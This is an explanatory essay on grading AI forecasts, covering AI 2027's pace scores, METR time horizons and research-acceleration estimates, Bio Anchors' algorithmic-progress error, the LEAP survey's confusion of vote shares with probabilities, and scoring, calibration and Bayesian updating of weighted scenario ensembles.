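The slower score comes from the erroneous graph that the AI 2027 team originally published. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdko compared that graph with GPT-5, OpenAI's new model in August 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve showed 4 hours by the end of the year. tdko wrote that this seemed to be strong evidence against the team's "superexponential" model, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. But the curve did not show what the team's model typically implied. The 1.04 comes from a comparison with a central example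 of the model's trajectories in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story.

The score of 0.66 is the right one for judging what the team told the public in April 2025, since it is based on the graph people saw, while 1.04 is better for deciding whether to trust the underlying model. The project reports both, and adds that its newer model would have scored somewhere in between had it existed in April 2025.

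The measured pace of progress depends as much on the starting score as on the predicted curve. For SWE-bench, the graders started from 72%, so by mid-2025 AI had made 2.5 of the 13 points of predicted progress, or 19%. In the discussion under *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, Aaron Staley noted that the benchmark's public leaderboard stood at 62.4–65% when AI 2027 appeared, and wished that AI 2027 had given its figure for the best score at the time. Measured from the leaderboard scores, AI had made about half of the predicted progress.

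The research speed-up has the same problem in a worse form. The project scored it at 17%, which looks like almost no growth. Kokotajlo attributes this to the team having overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. The speed-up then grew about as fast as expected, but from a lower level. As an invented example, suppose a scenario predicts a rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and graders later conclude that the real rise was from 1.05 to 1.23. The real rise is 0.03, or 15% of the predicted 0.2, when measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, but 0.18, or 90%, when measured from the real starting point of 1.05. A grader should report the wrong level and the nearly right growth separately, because they have different implications for what comes next.

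### What one number hides

The overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace does not describe any single trend. For example, the project's score for money was 80%, the average of 44% for valuation and 116% for revenue (the revenue figure is inferred from the other two). The 80% score greatly overstates the pace of valuation and greatly understates the pace of revenue.

The multiplier also changes the dates of events without changing their order, and in reality the order changed. AI 2027 puts the sidelining of people with safety sympathies in May 2027, which a pace of 75% would move to early 2028. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which loosely matches that passage, came in early 2026. The independent tracker's verdicts show a similar pattern. If political events can overtake technical ones, a policymaker who applies the 75% pace to the whole scenario will prepare for some political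 events too late.

Measurements can change after the grading, too. METR added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the rate of progress rose sharply. It had estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth on the new tasks at about tenfold a year. The AI Futures Project adjusted its comparison for the change, but a grader who mixed old and new measurements would have seen a jump caused partly by the change in tasks.

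Figures for computing power are harder to correct because outsiders mostly have to guess them. In February the graders' best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more computing power for a training run than OpenAI had for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they called their uncertainty extremely wide. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power behind its models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

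Kaplan's statement concerns one company and mostly later models, so it doesn't settle the February grade. But it fits the graders' guess that training runs had stopped growing, and it suggests that outside estimates of compute tend to be too high. Compute predictions graded from such estimates may have scored too well, which is another reason to distrust the 75% and 84% averages, since compute counts for nearly half of each.

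### The values for the end of 2026

In February the project listed what AI 2027 depicts for the end of 2026. With a few weeks to go, the comparison looks like this:

| Measure | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Latest figure | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | At least $50 billion in July | On pace or ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1 trillion in spring | Probably behind |
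| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | Overall progress about 1.7 times as fast because of AI, at one company | Probably ahead |
| 80% coding time horizon | About three work weeks (120 hours) | 30–40 hours, estimated indirectly | Behind |

The revenue figure follows from Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), which put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $100 billion by July. The larger company must have had at least half of that, with five more months to grow. Trading in private shares valued both companies at slightly above $1 trillion in spring, close to the story's value for April. The leader's valuation would have had to more than double by December to keep up with the story.

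The research speed-up has changed most since February. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and conclude that reality is 5 months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Reality took 19 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in 24, which gives a pace multiplier of about 1.26, compared with a score of 17% nine months earlier.

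The story's 1.9 applies only to software research, while METR's estimate covers progress as a whole, so the two aren't directly comparable. If software research normally supplies half of all progress, speeding it up 1.9 times makes overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. METR's central estimate is above that, but the bottom of its range, about 1.2 after attributing the same share to AI, is below it, so events could still be behind the story. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a new estimate of about 1.9 for Anthropic's acceleration, up from 1.7 and at least 1.5 in recent months. This matches the scenario's number only by coincidence, because it is the total acceleration from all causes.

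Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. "Probably ahead" is a fair verdict on METR's evidence, but accepting it requires trusting people who saw data that nobody else can see.

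Time horizons give the opposite impression. According to Naam, METR's chart put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had expected about 6 hours from the model's other scores. Todd also noted that its 50% horizon would be around 40 hours, while the longest task in METR's set takes 30. Because METR's tasks are becoming too short to measure horizons directly, the figure of 30–40 hours comes from a general capability index, on which about five points have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. In METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

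A horizon of 30–40 hours is between one and a half and two doublings short of 120 hours. At tenfold growth a year, closing that gap would take six or seven months. But the project's newer model has its own curve for a world moving at AI 2027's speed, which reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026. The 30–40 hour horizon is nearly six doublings behind that curve. Both curves go by the same name, and a grader who chooses between them after seeing the data can make the lag look modest or very large.

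Naam's more basic objection is that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to real work. In data from inside the companies, the 80% horizon is around 9 minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR knew that its horizons would be longer than those for experts working in their own field, perhaps by a factor of ten, but Naam finds gaps of 33 and 41 times. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

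AI 2027 predicted the time horizon on METR's scale, so these figures don't make that prediction wrong. But they weaken the inference from a long horizon to automated research. METR's finding of doubled progress has a similar weakness, because it mainly concerns tasks that are easy to measure.

### Tracing an error to its inputs

A multiplier measures how far off a forecast is, but to improve, a forecaster also needs to know why it was off. Numerical models are the easiest to examine because their inputs are visible, but finding the cause of an error can still be slow. As late as August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues have explored several explanations for the miss, including wrong parameter values and faults in the model's design, without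 reaching a firm conclusion.

Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, is an older forecast of when AI might match human abilities, so events have had more time to diverge from it. It compares the computing power needed to train such an AI with the computing power companies are likely to have. Cotra estimated the power needed by taking a weighted average of five guesses, some based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The model estimates the power available by multiplying growth in spending, in the computing power each dollar buys, and in the efficiency of training methods ("algorithmic progress"). The product is called effective compute. The model's central date was in the 2050s, which now looks decades too late.

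Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked the inputs against data from the research group Epoch. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%.

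Epoch estimates that computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows almost 11-fold a year and takes about six years to increase a millionfold. With Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow about 4.7-fold a year, and the same increase would take about nine years. The difference is much larger if companies stop adding computing power. Efficiency gains alone would deliver a millionfold increase in under 13 years at Epoch's rate and in about 53 at Cotra's. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress can therefore shift a forecast by a few years or several decades, depending on how long the boom in spending lasts.

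Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can optimise for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has built yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the study's rate accounts for the rest. Later research found that efficiency improves far more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, than on hard ones. Matching the 2012 system had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

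Even this diagnosis could change, because researchers infer algorithmic progress partly from estimates of how much computing power went into each model. Anthropic says public estimates for its own models have been too high. If that is right, better methods account for more of those models' ability than outsiders thought, and Cotra's figure was further off than Crox found.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated model that added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's figure for algorithmic progress was also far too low. When Astral Codex Ten reviewed the two models, the feedback loop had barely begun to have an effect, so it could not explain why reality was ahead of them. By November 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in its Anthropic investigation, thought the loop was having an effect. In *AI is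 dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace of progress that can plausibly be attributed to AI. If she is right, the next retrospective will have to separate two reasons why the forecast date was too late: methods improved faster than either model assumed, and Bio Anchors left out the feedback loop.

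## What a scenario's probability means

John Crox could check Cotra's growth rates because everyone agrees on what a growth rate measures. A scenario's probability is harder to check because forecasters often don't say what would have to happen for the probability to be right.

### Three conditions and four meanings

The invented simulator gave Licensing a weight of 0.2, Patchwork 0.5 and Hands-off 0.3. Events can count for or against these weights only if the scenarios exclude one another, together cover every possibility, and come with a rule for deciding which one occurred. The first two conditions are easy to meet in theory. A forecaster who doubts that the three scenarios cover everything can add an "other" category and take its weight from the other three.

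The rule is more often missing. Under Patchwork, the simulator gives an 80% chance that five or more states have frontier-AI safety laws. If Patchwork simply meant a world with those state laws, the figure would be 100%. Suppose a grader instead defines it as a world with the state laws and without a national approval law. If the two kinds of law are independent within each scenario, the simulator's figures give that world a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.42, so Patchwork's weight of 0.5 must refer to something else.

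People use "the probability of a scenario" for at least four different things:

| Meaning | What it measures for Patchwork | Total across the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Every detail | The chance that the whole story happens as written | Close to 0 for detailed stories |
| Class of events | The chance that events meet Patchwork's definition, whatever the details | 1, if the classes don't overlap and leave nothing out |
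| Nearest match | The chance that Patchwork fits events better than the other scenarios do | 1, barring ties, even if nothing fits well |
| Share of judges | The percentage of judges who will choose Patchwork | 100%, but these are not probabilities |

Planners can rarely use the probability that every detail of a scenario comes true, which falls with each added detail even when the detail makes the story more convincing. They usually want the probability of the class of futures the scenario represents. It is easier to ask which scenario will match best, but one always will, even if none matches well. If every AI company had gone bankrupt in 2025 and no government had legislated, Hands-off would still have been the best match. A scenario's probability of being the best match also depends on the alternatives, so adding a fourth scenario that resembles Patchwork would lower Patchwork's probability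 even if nobody had changed their mind about the future.

### The expert panel's 23%

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations in 2025. The survey's first wave set out three scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, which also writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into months or days.

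The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported a 23% "chance" of the world most closely mirroring the rapid scenario, which turned a forecast about the share of the panel into the probability of a nearest match. The institute's forum announcement shortened this to a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, which looks like the probability of a class of events.

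In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first objected to the choice of scenarios. Respondents could not answer "none of these", so anyone who expected AI to stall had to express this as support for the slow scenario, which already includes substantial progress. Starting the scale so high may also have pulled answers upwards. Testing this would require a second version of the question with a lower starting point.

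One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. The author added that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, but agreed that the published results needed the words "best matching". People disagreed widely about what the slow scenario meant. Bouchard read it as describing nearly human-level AI, while some respondents thought AI had already reached the level it describes in 2025.

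Bouchard put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That estimate now looks too low, at least for software. The slow scenario's freelance jobs take a person eight hours, while the indirect estimate of the best AI's 80% time horizon is now 30–40 hours, although on benchmark tasks rather than real jobs. The objection to the question still holds, though. If AI in 2030 writes software at the level of the rapid scenario while household robots remain at the level of the slow one, each judge will have to decide how much weight to give each. Respondents to the survey had to choose the best fit overall, but received no weights for doing so.

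### A share of votes is not a chance of winning

Bouchard's second objection is more serious. A forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" doesn't give the probability of rapid progress, just as a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the probability that he wins the election.

Suppose that 100 judges will choose between two scenarios, rapid and slow. Anna is certain that they will split 60–40 in favour of rapid. Ben is certain that they will all agree, and gives a 60% chance that they choose rapid and a 40% chance that they choose slow. Both expect an average share of 60% for rapid (Ben's is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0), but Anna is certain that rapid will win the vote, while Ben gives it a 40% chance of losing. If the judges split 60–40, both get a perfect score for their forecast of the share, although Ben had considered this split impossible. If the judges all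 choose rapid, both miss by 40 percentage points, although Ben had thought this the most likely result.

Ben answers 60% only because of how the institute scores the question. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), the institute uses squared error, which rewards a forecaster for giving the average of the possible results. If it used absolute error, Ben would do best by answering 100%.

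The gap between shares and probabilities can be large. In an example adapted from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the judges to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer to the panel's question is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Conversely, her probability of rapid progress is (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), where *s* is the share she reports, *a* is the share she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens and *b* is the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. With the same expectations about the judges, a reported share of 23% would mean a probability of only about 4%. If she expected 10% of the judges to choose "rapid" by mistake, it would mean about 16%.

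This formula can't correct the published average, because nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) who took part, later said he had misread it. titotal suspects that many others did too, since even the report itself mixed up the different versions.

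The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. Nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob how his peers will vote still produces useful information, because it separates his own view from the panel's. titotal answers that one number can't separate the two, because a forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

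titotal's remedy is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to ask for the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice. Only the second answer can be scored, but comparing the two shows how far a forecaster trusts the judges. This seems clearly better than the original question, and the extra length is a small price for knowing what the answers mean.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. titotal accepted this, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

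### What changed in 2026

A later survey replaced the share with a probability. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts chose most often at the end of 2030. Anna would now answer 100% for rapid and Ben 60%. The researchers also told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts.

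Respondents had to imagine the panel, so nobody can score their answers unless someone convenes a real one in 2030. The survey also showed them the average shares from an earlier survey (about 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid), which may have influenced their answers. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance that the panel's most common choice will be either moderate or rapid progress, but Karger and colleagues still describe the results as probabilities that the world will end up in each scenario.

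LEAP's own members took an abridged version of this survey in February 2026. The median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the figure in the other survey. This isn't comparable with the panel's 2025 figure of 23%, which was a mean, and the question had changed since then, so the closeness of the two numbers isn't evidence that opinion on the panel had hardly moved.

Other answers suggest that opinion did move. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means "technology of the century", like electricity, and 9 means "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These averages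 don't give new weights for the three scenarios, because the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 and the scale measures AI's effects on society by 2040.

The same wave shows why it matters whether a weight refers to a class or to the nearest match. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, about the same as the panel had given the rapid scenario for 2030. If the rapid scenario means a world where AI really does surpass the best human minds, the panel seems to expect it much too early to fit its own timeline. But a world can fall well short of that and still resemble the rapid scenario more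 than the moderate one. (Combining medians like this is rough, so the comparison can only suggest an explanation.)

Forecasts can also use scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the next wave, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A month later, the panel's forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. People who disagree about the chance of rapid progress can use the same pair of forecasts. But a grader still has to know which scenario occurred to check them, and can never test the forecast for the other one.

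### Whether to give probabilities at all

Climate scientists argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities long before AI forecasters did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to give any of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001). The panel's projections of warming by 2100 ran from 1.4°C to 5.8°C, and a government would want to know whether the top of that range was likely or remote. Schneider's best argument was that if experts don't assign probabilities, the people who use the scenarios will do it anyway, with less knowledge.

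Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), also in *Nature*. They argued that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated observations, but a society's future happens only once and depends on choices people have yet to make. In their view, probabilities from experts would therefore make the future seem better known than it is.

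The point about repetition is the weaker half of this reply. Each election also happens only once, yet forecasters give probabilities for elections, and others can score those probabilities across many cases. The point about choices is stronger, and it applies fully to AI governance, where a frightening scenario may lead a government to prevent it. To weight the five AI futures it published in June 2026, the Government Office for Science would have had to assume what Britain will do, but departments are using the scenarios to decide that.

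Weights can also defeat the purpose of a set like this. If the office gave Take-Off a 5% chance, a busy department might prepare for the other four futures and ignore the one that could do the most damage. The office would also first have to say whether 5% was the chance of the story as written, of a class of similar futures, or of Take-Off being the closest of the five to what happens.

Still, a department with a limited budget can't avoid judging likelihoods. If it spends nothing on Take-Off, it is treating that future as too unlikely or too hard to prepare for. It can make the judgement easier by working out how likely a scenario must be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would save £20 billion in a future like Take-Off and nothing in any other. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of such a future is above 5%. Officials may well agree on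 whether the probability is above 5% even if they can't agree on an exact figure.

The most defensible approach is to assign probabilities to defined events and not to the stories. If someone wrote resolution criteria for the office's capability scores, forecasters could give a probability for each score in 2030, which Schneider's governments could use. The stories would still be useful for showing how high capability might combine with, say, poor security.

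Even if a set of scenarios has no probability weights, graders can check its coverage. They can also test its if-then claims wherever the condition is met. For example, if a scenario assumes that wide adoption of AI leads to large job losses, a country with wide adoption and stable employment counts against that assumption. A department can also take the policy that looked best across all five futures and compare its expected results with what it would have achieved in the real one.

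## Testing calibration when history happens only once

The invented simulator gave Licensing a weight of 0.2. Even if everyone agrees on what Licensing means and on who will decide whether it has happened, the outcome at the end of 2026 won't show whether 0.2 was right. A single outcome can refute only a weight of 0 or 1. A scenario with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five, but it wouldn't be rare for it to happen either.

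Weather forecasters can check their 20% forecasts because they make new ones every day, whereas 2026 happens only once. But a weighted ensemble also implies probabilities for many smaller events, such as individual laws, contracts and model releases, and graders can score those.

### Smaller forecasts from a weighted ensemble

To find the simulator's overall probability for an event *E*, multiply each scenario's weight by the probability of *E* in that scenario, then add the results:

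P(*E*) = *w*₁P(*E* | *S*₁) + *w*₂P(*E* | *S*₂) + … + *w*ₙP(*E* | *S*ₙ)

Here *w*₁ is the weight of scenario *S*₁, and P(*E* | *S*₁) is the probability of the event if that scenario happens. Statisticians call the result a mixture. For the national approval law, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.236. The same formula gives 0.52 for the state laws and 0.30 for the pause in training. If an ensemble consists of many equally likely runs of a model, the formula gives the share of runs in which the event occurs.

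Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, have linked scenarios to small forecasts in a similar way. CSET's *Future Indices* describes three ways US–China tensions and the AI industry might develop over five years. The analysts broke each scenario down into near-term predictors and chose measurable quantities for a crowd to forecast. The choice of questions matters because if an event is equally likely under all three scenarios, we can't use its outcome to judge which scenario is more likely.

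When the combined forecast is bad, we can't tell from its score whether the weights or the probabilities within the scenarios are at fault. A simulator with a single scenario that gave 0.236, 0.52 and 0.30 would get the same score as the one with three scenarios. Forecasting what happens *if* some condition holds also seems to be a separate skill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but the AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional ones. A simulator built from language models might therefore have sensible weights but bad probabilities within each scenario.

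### Scoring the invented example

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and more negative scores are worse.

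| Question | Combined forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National approval law | 0.236 | No | 0.056 | −0.27 |
| Five or more states with safety laws | 0.52 | Yes | 0.230 | −0.65 |
| Leading developer pauses training | 0.30 | Yes | 0.490 | −1.20 |
| Mean | | | 0.259 | −0.71 |

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only if *p* equals *q*.

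The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and nearly 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had said 0% would get minus infinity. The logarithmic score is better for scenarios about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, though a single overconfident forecast can outweigh a long record of good ones.

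The simulator did slightly worse on both scores than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have a mean Brier score of 0.25 and a mean logarithmic score of −0.69. This is only weak evidence that its probabilities were wrong. Even if they were all exactly right, its expected mean Brier score would be 0.213. If the three events are independent within each scenario, it would still score 0.259 or worse about 41% of the time.

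### Updating the weights

The outcomes also change how likely each scenario looks. By Bayes' rule, a scenario's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. If the events are independent within each scenario, that probability is the product of the scenario's probabilities for the three outcomes.

| Scenario | Old weight | Probability of no, yes, yes | Old weight × probability | New weight |
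|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018 | 0.0036 | 0.03 |
| Patchwork | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | 0.1080 | 0.92 |
| Hands-off | 0.3 | 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0196 | 0.0059 | 0.05 |

Patchwork ends with by far the most weight, even though the pause in training was twice as likely under Licensing. This doesn't show that the simulator's makers were right to think Patchwork most likely at the start, because the update takes their original weights as given. The outcomes multiply the odds of Patchwork against Licensing by 12, whatever the starting odds. With equal starting weights, Patchwork would have ended at 0.85. If it had started at only 0.1, with Licensing at 0.6, it would still have ended first, at 0.56.

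The update also compares the scenarios only with one another, so if all three were poor, the least poor would still get most of the weight. The sum of the fourth column is a better warning sign. It is the probability the simulator gave to this exact combination of outcomes, and at 0.117 it is slightly lower than the 0.125 that three coin tosses would give.

The figure of 0.92 may also be too high. Suppose a frightening accident prompted both the state laws and the pause. Multiplying the probabilities as if the three outcomes were independent would then count some of the evidence twice.

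### Calibration over many forecasts

With a few hundred settled forecasts, a grader can draw a reliability diagram by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and plotting the share of each group that came true against the stated probability. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that events happened more often than the forecaster said. An overconfident forecaster's points form a line flatter than the diagonal. For example, events given a 10% probability might happen 30% of the time, and events given 90% only 70% of the time.

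A forecaster can be well calibrated and nearly useless. If 3% of bills in a legislature become law, a forecaster who gives every bill 3% has a point exactly on the diagonal, but can't tell which bills will pass. The mean Brier score allows for this. If all the forecasts in each group share the same probability, the score splits into three parts:

mean Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + *f*(1 − *f*)

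Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that came true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, *f*. The forecaster of bills has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so the score is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. This looks much better than the simulator's 0.259, but only because bills nearly always fail, which is why Brier scores from different sets of questions should not be compared.

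Small samples leave even the direction of an error in doubt. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) also covers 23 yes-or-no questions from an earlier series on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The forecasters scored 0.48 on a measure where 1 is perfect calibration and lower values mean underconfidence. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.00, so they may have been very underconfident or about right.

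### Forecasts that fail together

Suppose a simulator gave a 30% probability to each of 20 events, and 10 of them happened. If the events were independent, the standard error of the observed share would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 0.10. The observed share of 50% is about two standard errors above 30%, which is fair evidence that the forecasts were too low.

Events in AI governance often have causes in common. One accident, election or leap in capability could affect most of the 20. If the correlation between every pair is *ρ*, then *n* forecasts are worth only about

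*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, a number called the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.3, the 20 forecasts are worth 20 / 6.7, or about three. The standard error rises to about 0.27, and 10 events out of 20 is no longer surprising. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps: however many there are, they are never worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

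A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. In the invented simulator, the national approval law and the pause are independent within each scenario, but their overall correlation is about 0.27 because both are much more likely under Licensing. Any ensemble whose scenarios differ from one another will produce correlations like this between the events it forecasts.

Graders can use an ensemble to allow for dependence between events. They can draw thousands of imaginary histories from it, score the simulator against each, and see where its score against real history falls among those scores. The 41% in the invented example comes from an exact version of this test. The test works only if the simulator is right about which events tend to happen together, so graders should also choose questions with different causes.

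### Repeated issues and baselines

To test the weights themselves, the makers would have to release the simulation many times. If they released a version every year with new weights for the next year, and kept each version unchanged, then after 20 years they could count how often scenarios with a weight of 0.2 had happened. With one such scenario per release and independent years, the standard error would be about 0.09, so they could hardly tell a true 20% from a true 30%. Monthly releases would provide less than twelve times as much information, because forecasts made in January and February cover nearly the same history. The makers will also keep improving the simulator, so the first version's record would be little evidence of how well calibrated the tenth is.

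Comparing the simulator with a baseline on the same questions can give an answer sooner. The usual measure is the skill score, 1 − (simulator's Brier score / baseline's Brier score), which is positive if the simulator did better. Against a baseline of 50% for every event, the invented simulator has a skill of −0.03. Against a baseline of 10% for every event, on the assumption that things mostly stay the same, its skill is 0.52. The makers could report whichever score they liked, so graders should choose a hard-to-beat baseline in advance.

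Simple baselines are often hard to beat. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the extended trend.

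### A hit rate without probabilities

The State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it graded from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Few forecasters publish a record this complete, but it can't show whether the predictions were calibrated, because they have no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be almost perfectly calibrated if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if each had been given 80%.

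The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions name specific and unlikely events. This is a good point, but it needs a numerical baseline. A hit rate of 48% would be outstanding if other forecasters had given the same events a 15% chance at the time, but poor if they had given them a 70% chance.

The yearly results don't show whether the predictions are improving either. With half credit for partial hits, scores range from 44% for the 2018 edition to 75% for the 2019 edition, and the 2025 edition scored 45%. Each edition had only 6 to 10 graded predictions. For eight independent predictions, each with an even chance of being right, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so swings of this size could easily be luck.

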